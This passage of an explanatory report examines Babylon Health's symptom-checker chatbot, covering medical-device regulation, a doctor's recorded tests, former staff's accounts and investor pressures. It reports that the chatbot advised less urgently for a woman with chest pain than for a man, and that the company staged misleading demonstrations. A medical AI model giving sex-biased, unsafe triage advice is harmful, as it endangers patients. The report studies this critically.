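A member of the House of Lords later asked for an independent review of the outcomes of the government's work with Babylon. The health department said it had no plans for one and pointed to the Ipsos MORI report, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. This was a poor answer about the chatbot, because the evaluators had said in advance that they would not fully assess it.

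### How the rules have changed

Britain nearly got stricter rules for medical software while Babylon was still growing, but it left the EU before the new Medical Device Regulation applied there. The regulation, which took full effect in May 2021, puts most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so its makers need an outside assessment. Babylon's chatbot was already a medical device, though Lintern writes that the regulation would have made it one. The regulation would probably have moved it to a higher class. Babylon said it was applying for European certification anyway.

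The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and the commission reported a year later. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that makers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, which leaves others with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits. It suggested that some of these products may need more than self-registration before use. It also asked for a clearer definition of a medical device and for fines when makers break the law.

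Other proposals cover the period after release. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares one of them to the L-plates used by learner drivers in Britain. A new model would first be used under close supervision, then gain fuller authorisation if it performed well with real patients. The commission also wants the public to be able to look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. Such a system might have let a patient in 2021 learn about reports on Babylon's chatbot without a freedom of information request. The MHRA's announcement does not mention Babylon, so it does not show that the case led to the reform.

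The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Acceptance alone does not change the law, and makers of Class I devices can keep registering their own products until new regulations are in place.

In the EU, the AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems. These duties cover AI medical devices that already need an outside assessment, so a device's class matters under the Act too. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

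The US has done little to regulate symptom checkers. In 2021, according to MedCity News, a chatbot needed no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it was not a diagnostic tool. The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance on mobile medical apps covers simple symptom checklists that suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. The agency says some of these may be medical devices, but it does not intend to enforce the rules against them because it considers the risk low.

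### Is ChatGPT Health a medical device?

ChatGPT Health, which answers questions using health records that people upload, has reopened the argument about small-print disclaimers. OpenAI says the service is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer supports the view that the product is not a medical device, whereas Babylon had accepted that its chatbot was one and put it in the lowest class.

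Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, two students writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, reject that view in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*. US law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. They point out that the FDA need not take the maker's word for this and can consider how the product works and how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbots about symptoms. Martin and Peile argue that if the company does not build in safeguards against such use, diagnosis is part of the product's intended use, regardless of the wording on its website.

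Martin and Peile are right that a disclaimer can't settle whether a chatbot is a medical device. Their inference that a predictable use is an intended use is less secure, because people also type symptoms into search engines, and few would call a search engine a medical device. They have a partial reply, which is that ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to a person's own records and a general medical website does not. But they are arguing for what the FDA should do, and acknowledge that it currently leaves such chatbots unregulated.

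Pye (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in Britain or the EU at launch, and that the company confirmed it first had to complete additional compliance measures. The British law firm Lewis Silkin's *Ali Vaziri comments for Vogue Business on AI health chatbots* (2026) also warns of possible duties under device law and the AI Act, despite OpenAI's careful disclaimers. Vaziri adds that data protection law sets strict requirements for such a service in Europe but doesn't make it impossible.

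### Would stricter rules have helped?

In 2018, McCartney cited Babylon to argue that medical AI had "no clear regulator, no clear trial process, and no clear accountability trail". HTN reports that 73% of those who later answered the national commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so this is not a poll of doctors or patients. *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's reading of the 761 responses, concludes that respondents favour significant reform but not a complete overhaul.

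The main argument against heavier rules is that they could delay software updates. Regulators designed device approval for products that stay the same, but developers revise software constantly. Babylon replaced its chatbot's whole method in 2018, so patients could have learned little about the new version from a certificate for the 2016 one. If each update needs a new approval, a company may put off fixing known errors. The commission accepts that the present framework makes timely updates difficult and could keep useful products from patients. Trade bodies such as the BioIndustry Association want rules in proportion to the risk, with safeguards "introduced at the right time".

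ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from Cambridge University, calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, because much of the hoped-for innovation cannot happen without institutions that people trust. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell a regulator how much evidence to demand from a symptom checker.

NHS England's 2018 review is a reason to doubt that stricter classification would have been enough to protect patients. Officials outside the company examined Babylon's safety case and passed it when the company's main published evidence was a role-play with 100 invented patients. An outside assessor working under Class IIa might have done the same. The higher class would have protected patients only if the assessor had insisted on seeing how the chatbot performed with real patients.

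## Testimony from critics and staff, and the role of investors

Regulators published little about the chatbot, so much of the public evidence against it came from individuals. These people, often all called whistleblowers, had access to different information. David Watkins, the cancer doctor who reported the chatbot to regulators, never worked for Babylon, so he could see what advice the software gave but not how it worked. Former employees saw how Babylon built and sold the software, but most of them spoke anonymously or after the company had failed.

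### What Watkins recorded

Watkins worked at the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital, and posted on Twitter as "Dr Murphy". Between 2017 and 2020 he published dozens of screen recordings of the chatbot, according to MedCity News' *Babylon Health’s CEO ‘Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes’*. He said in Pulse's *Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app* that he entered invented symptoms, choosing common complaints such as colds and possible emergencies such as chest pain.

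In his best-known test, from September 2019, he described to the chatbot a 59-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea, once as a woman and once as a man. Undark reports that the chatbot suggested depression or a panic attack for the woman, but for the man it added serious heart problems and advised going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance.

Only the patient's sex differed, so this is good evidence that the chatbot gave less urgent advice because the patient was a woman. The software's design may explain this. Heart attacks are less common in women of that age, and a slightly lower estimated probability could lead the software to give milder advice. That doesn't make the advice safe, because a woman with those symptoms may still be having a heart attack. Babylon replied in a conciliatory tone, acknowledging bias as a problem in health care but defending its symptom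 checker.

The chatbot also failed with men. On the BBC programme Newsnight in February 2020, Watkins entered the details of an older male smoker with chest pain. The chatbot suggested gastritis or a sickle cell crisis and advised seeing a GP within six hours. Amitava Banerjee, a cardiologist, confirmed on the programme that a heart attack was far more likely, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11*. A year earlier, Watkins had entered the details of a 66-year-old woman with a painful breast lump, and the chatbot listed osteoporosis among the most likely causes (Powell, 2026, *Can the NHS crisis be solved by partnering with tech start-ups?*).

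Watkins says a journalist told him in 2018 that Babylon's medical director had accused him of editing his videos to make the chatbot look bad. Two years later, Babylon admitted that some of the errors he had found were real.

### The "troll" statement

Watkins revealed his name on 24 February 2020 at a Royal Society of Medicine debate. Babylon issued a press release the same day calling him a "troll". It said he had spent hundreds of hours running 2,400 tests and had raised concerns about fewer than 100 of them. It also said a panel of senior clinicians, whom it did not name, had found 20 "genuine errors". Babylon said it had fixed these but did not confirm which they were, according to MedCity News.

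Dividing 20 by 2,400 gives 0.8%, the figure that TechCrunch's *AI chatbot maker Babylon Health attacks clinician in PR stunt* (2020) drew from the release. Dividing 20 by the roughly 100 tests that Watkins flagged gives 20%. Neither is an error rate for the chatbot. The 0.8% figure counts the chatbot as correct in every test that Watkins didn't flag. Watkins also disputed the total of 2,400, telling TechCrunch that he had completed only 800 to 900 triage conversations. He suspected that Babylon had included conversations that broke off when the app stalled. The 20% figure leaves out the unflagged tests, and both figures depend on what Babylon's own panel accepted as an error.

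Even an agreed count would be little help in estimating how often ordinary users got bad advice, because Watkins was looking for faults. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice for one combination of symptoms and good advice for everything else. A tester who enters that combination in 50 of 100 tests will find an error rate of 50%. If one in 1,000 ordinary users has those symptoms, the error rate across all ordinary users is 0.1%. Repeat tests can also lower the tester's figure, because checking a repaired fault ten times adds ten correct answers.

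Watkins told TechCrunch that it was absurd to treat his testing as a measure of the chatbot. The same objection applies to his estimate, in that interview, that he found problems in a third to a half of his tests. But his recordings show that the public was using software with dangerous faults, some of which Babylon acknowledged.

Babylon also said that people had used its AI millions of times and that "not one single patient" had reported harm. But patients who die cannot complain, as TechCrunch pointed out, and others may never learn that bad advice delayed their treatment.

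Babylon had looked up Watkins's use of the app to write its statement. In *Chatbot Babylon fires back at Twitter critic*, it told Lovett that the tests were plainly hypothetical and that it had released only "non-personal statistical data". This defence is weak because Babylon tied the data to his Twitter name on the day he revealed his identity. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, told TechCrunch that it would look into any complaint, which is not a finding against Babylon.

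Babylon and Watkins also disagree about who refused to talk. Babylon said it had repeatedly invited Watkins to meet its doctors. Watkins told Pulse that he had asked for a meeting with the company and regulators in May 2018, and that nobody had acknowledged the request. He asked how people inside Babylon were supposed to raise concerns if this was how it treated a critic.

### What former employees described

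Hugh Harvey, the former regulatory affairs employee, is the most useful of the insiders because he gives his name and describes things he saw. When he applied in 2016, Babylon was offering the public an app it described as AI-driven, but the company's leaders told him at his interview that the AI was unfinished. He told MedCity News that the spreadsheets he found when he started held "just decision trees", which are fixed series of questions in which each answer determines the next. *Deceptive Stories About Scale* (Powell, 2026) reports that staff who spoke to WIRED in 2023 also described decision trees.

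Such software can be safe, and call handlers on the NHS 111 telephone line also work through set questions. Harvey complains that Babylon sold it as something else. He also says the company quickly started building the probabilistic model it promoted in 2018.

Harvey says the real system often froze, so staff slept in the office for several nights and built a "big, flashy-looking thing" solely for a BBC filming session. Powell reports that a designer told WIRED a colleague had slept in the office the night before a BBC interview to build a working demonstration. The accounts agree that the demonstration was rushed, but only Harvey says Babylon rigged it to look more accurate than the product.

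Babylon gave another demonstration at the June 2018 event where it claimed to match doctors. Parsa showed a video of a patient getting a diagnosis through a new video-call portal and told the audience, "None of this is a show, all of this will be in the market." Two former senior employees told Sifted that a marketing firm had made the video as a mock-up. One of them said that Babylon had developed several of the parts, but that the portal as a whole did not yet exist. Although "will be" could refer to a product still in development, "none of this is a show" is hard to reconcile with a mock-up.

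Watkins also received anonymous emails from former staff, some of which MedCity News reviewed. One former employee called the chatbot "not AI at all" and complained that its probabilities came from doctors' subjective estimates. The 2018 version did use AI, since probabilistic models of that kind are a long-established form of it. Harvey also objected to the use of subjective estimates, which Babylon described openly in its 2018 paper.

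Watkins says that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking openly in 2018. Kampmann (2024), in *Venture capital, the fetish of artificial intelligence*, also writes that Babylon used such agreements, and the threat of lawsuits, to silence people even after they left. Neither quotes an agreement or names a former employee whom Babylon sued. Many technology companies use these agreements to protect trade secrets, so whether Babylon's were unusual would depend largely on their wording.

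Most of these details came out in September and October 2023, after the collapse, so hindsight may have affected people's memories. Neither Babylon nor Parsa replied to MedCity News or Sifted. Some staff had complained much earlier. Undark quoted a Forbes investigation in 2019 in which current and former employees said that Babylon had rushed out poorly vetted software and exaggerated how well it worked. Babylon strongly rejected those claims.

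Harvey had also spoken out before the collapse, although MedCity News writes that he had not. In 2020, Newsnight used his criticism that no one had assessed how well the app worked, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health exits last NHS hospital contract as a ‘distraction’*. On the same programme, Keith Grimes, Babylon's clinical innovation director, insisted that the chatbot gave patients safe information.

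### How publicity and NHS contracts helped to raise money

Harvey recalled that Babylon's sales staff seemed to be describing different products from the ones he and his colleagues were building. He had not sat in on the negotiations, so this is partly hearsay. Two academic case studies offer a reason a company might work that way.

David Kampmann, an Oxford researcher, drew on 81 interviews with investors, doctors, civil servants and others. He did his fieldwork between 2018 and 2022, before Babylon's collapse. His argument, made in Marxist terms, begins with how venture capital works. Investors buy shares in a loss-making company at a price based on profits it might make one day. The company spends their money on growth and must find new investors before the money runs out. It therefore needs a story about future profits that investors will still believe at the next funding round.

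Babylon said its chatbot would reduce the number of consultations with paid doctors. By 2019, according to Kampmann, the company was also telling investors that more users would bring more data, which would improve the chatbot and attract still more users. Vostok New Ventures, a Swedish shareholder in Babylon, wrote in 2020 that "the player with the most data will produce the best diagnoses".

But the 2018 chatbot did not learn its probabilities from users, so more conversations would not automatically improve them. Kampmann reached the same conclusion from his interviews, including one at Babylon's London office in February 2020.

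Alison Powell, of the London School of Economics, focuses on the NHS. Her study uses press coverage, company documents and earlier research, including Kampmann's, so the two studies are not independent. She argues that Babylon practised blitzscaling, which means putting very fast growth ahead of efficiency and caution to win a market. Sifted reports that Parsa gave senior staff a book on the method after the 2019 funding round. A large contract can help a company growing this way raise money even before its product has worked.

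In January 2017, for example, newspapers reported that Babylon would power NHS 111 with AI. Babylon took part in a pilot but never won the final contract. Three months after the reports, it raised $60 million. In 2020 it announced a partnership with an NHS hospital trust in Wolverhampton that was meant to serve 300,000 people. Powell writes that only 5,000 signed up, though the article she cites dates from May 2020, a few months into the deal.

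Watkins, citing Babylon's public relations agency, reports that the June 2018 event produced 111 articles with a potential audience of more than 200 million. In *Bye Bye Babylon* (2023), Rory Cellan-Jones, a former BBC technology correspondent, counts himself among those who overhyped the company.

Powell's argument fits the order of events best for the 2017 and 2019 funding rounds. By her own account, the NHS pilot came just after Babylon's first venture funding, so it can't explain that round. By the 2021 listing, most of Babylon's growth was coming from American contracts.

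There is less evidence about what persuaded investors. The Times, quoted by NHS For Sale, said the NHS deals helped Babylon to "woo investors". But Hussein Kanji, an early backer, told Sifted he invested because of the big vision, the founder and a market that technology was clearly going to change. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which provided about half of the 2019 money, declined Kampmann's interview request.

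The most direct evidence that fundraising shaped the product comes from a former senior leader, who told Sifted that Parsa had privately told them "we can't pick a single condition to focus on", because doing so would break promises to investors. This is one anonymous recollection, but it is consistent with Babylon's attempt to build many products at once.

### Other explanations

Political support may have helped Babylon as much as its AI did. In *Why Matt Hancock's promotion of Babylon worries doctors*, Clarke (2018) criticised Hancock, then health secretary, for praising the company in speeches and in a newspaper supplement that Babylon had sponsored. His office said he had not known about the sponsorship. Dominic Cummings, later the prime minister's chief adviser, advised Babylon on communications and senior recruitment in 2018, according to *Conflict of interest questions over Cummings'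 job at health tech firm* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2019). Babylon executives met ministers 17 times between 2015 and 2022, according to NHS For Sale.

Hancock took office in July 2018, after the 2017 funding round and the opening of GP at Hand, so his enthusiasm can't explain Babylon's early success, though it may have reassured investors in 2019. Hospitals also had their own reasons for signing contracts. One NHS executive told Kampmann that building up staff and services takes three to five years, and that anything quicker "is AI!"

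These pressures help explain why Babylon won business, but it lost money on that business partly because of how the NHS pays practices. A practice that receives a fixed fee per patient does well when patients need few appointments, but Babylon advertised a doctor at any hour. A commentator in Pulse argues that such a promise risks creating demand that nobody can afford. The chatbot did little to reduce that demand. According to Powell, about 55% of GP at Hand's patients used the symptom checker but did not think it replaced a consultation.

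Expansion abroad was harder than Babylon expected. In Missouri, many patients in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had no smartphone that could run the app. Babylon built a web version and sent staff door to door to sign people up, which added $3–5 million to its costs, a former employee told Sifted. In Asia it needed scores of local doctors to enter medical data, because a headache and fever that suggest a cold in Britain may mean dengue fever there. According to Kampmann, Babylon's pitch in 2019 was that it could reach more patients at "almost zero marginal costs".

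Babylon ran out of money mostly because of the cost of its American patients' care. The investor argument better explains why it took on so many of those patients when its British service had never made a profit. Kampmann notes that rising interest rates in 2022 then made it harder for all unprofitable start-ups to raise money. In an easier market, Babylon might have lasted longer even if its chatbot had been no better.

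### The Theranos comparison

Critics often compare Babylon with Theranos, an American company that claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Watkins drew the comparison in 2020 to argue for independent testing. After Babylon collapsed, he told MedCity News that Parsa "should spend some time with Elizabeth Holmes", the founder of Theranos, who is in prison. In 2022, a US jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

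Babylon and Theranos both made bold claims before they had good evidence, used confidentiality agreements and attracted famous supporters. But Theranos hid its machines from outside scrutiny and secretly ran many tests on other companies' equipment. Anyone could download Babylon's chatbot and try it. Babylon also published its 2018 study, including the results that critics used against it.

No court or regulator is known to have found that Babylon or Parsa committed fraud. One academic told Kampmann that the company's claims about its symptom checker "were just a lie, basically!", but a fraud case would need proof that someone knowingly misled investors to get their money. The mock-up video might interest a prosecutor, but nobody has shown that an investor relied on it. Telecare Aware asks whether Babylon was "all a fraud" but reports no legal finding. It also notes that Watkins and Harvey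 were describing events from some years earlier, and that Babylon could have since improved its software.

### How people use the case now

haverin, in *All of This Has Happened Before*, compares Babylon with three other troubled health-technology ventures: Olive AI, IBM Watson Health and Carbon Health. The article finds that all four sold their products before anyone had independently proved their value, and used prestigious partners as a substitute for evidence. But it looks only at failures. Successful companies may have done the same things, so the pattern can't show which habits cause a collapse.

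The article also says that outside scrutiny eventually forced a reckoning, and gives the criticism in The Lancet as an example. Babylon announced its largest funding round nine months after that criticism appeared, so investors either did not know about it or did not think it mattered enough to keep them from investing.

Parsa soon returned to medical AI. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health’s Parsa founds new AI medical assistant venture, Quadrivia* criticizes him for starting the company within a month of Babylon's collapse, which had left 2.4 million Rwandans "in the lurch".

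Powell argues that Babylon's vagueness about what its software did helped it sell products before the relevant rules applied, and that tools such as ChatGPT may be reopening the same regulatory gap. Her warning does not depend on ChatGPT being as inaccurate as Babylon's chatbot. She also writes that the MHRA announced in 2020 that it would reclassify Babylon's devices, though the account of her talk attributes the announcement to Babylon. If either version is right, the agency eventually questioned the chatbot's low-risk classification.

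The link to whistleblower law is weaker. None of Powell's three recommendations concerns whistleblowers, and Kampmann discusses confidentiality agreements as a way of controlling workers without proposing a new law. Britain already had a law that applied, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, under which a confidentiality agreement cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as properly reporting a danger to health. Babylon's staff may still have feared the cost of a legal fight, even one they would have won.

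Recent AI laws would have only partly helped Babylon's critics and staff. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at companies that develop the largest models. It covers catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people, so it would not apply to a symptom checker that missed heart attacks in individual patients.

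The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it that they learn about through work. Its main duties for medical devices do not yet apply, so there are few breaches to report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, is more relevant to Babylon's case. As introduced, it would protect warnings about dangers to public health and stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection.

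All these measures are for people who work for or with a company. Watkins tested the app as a member of the public, so none of these measures would have stopped Babylon from publishing his test data and calling him a troll.
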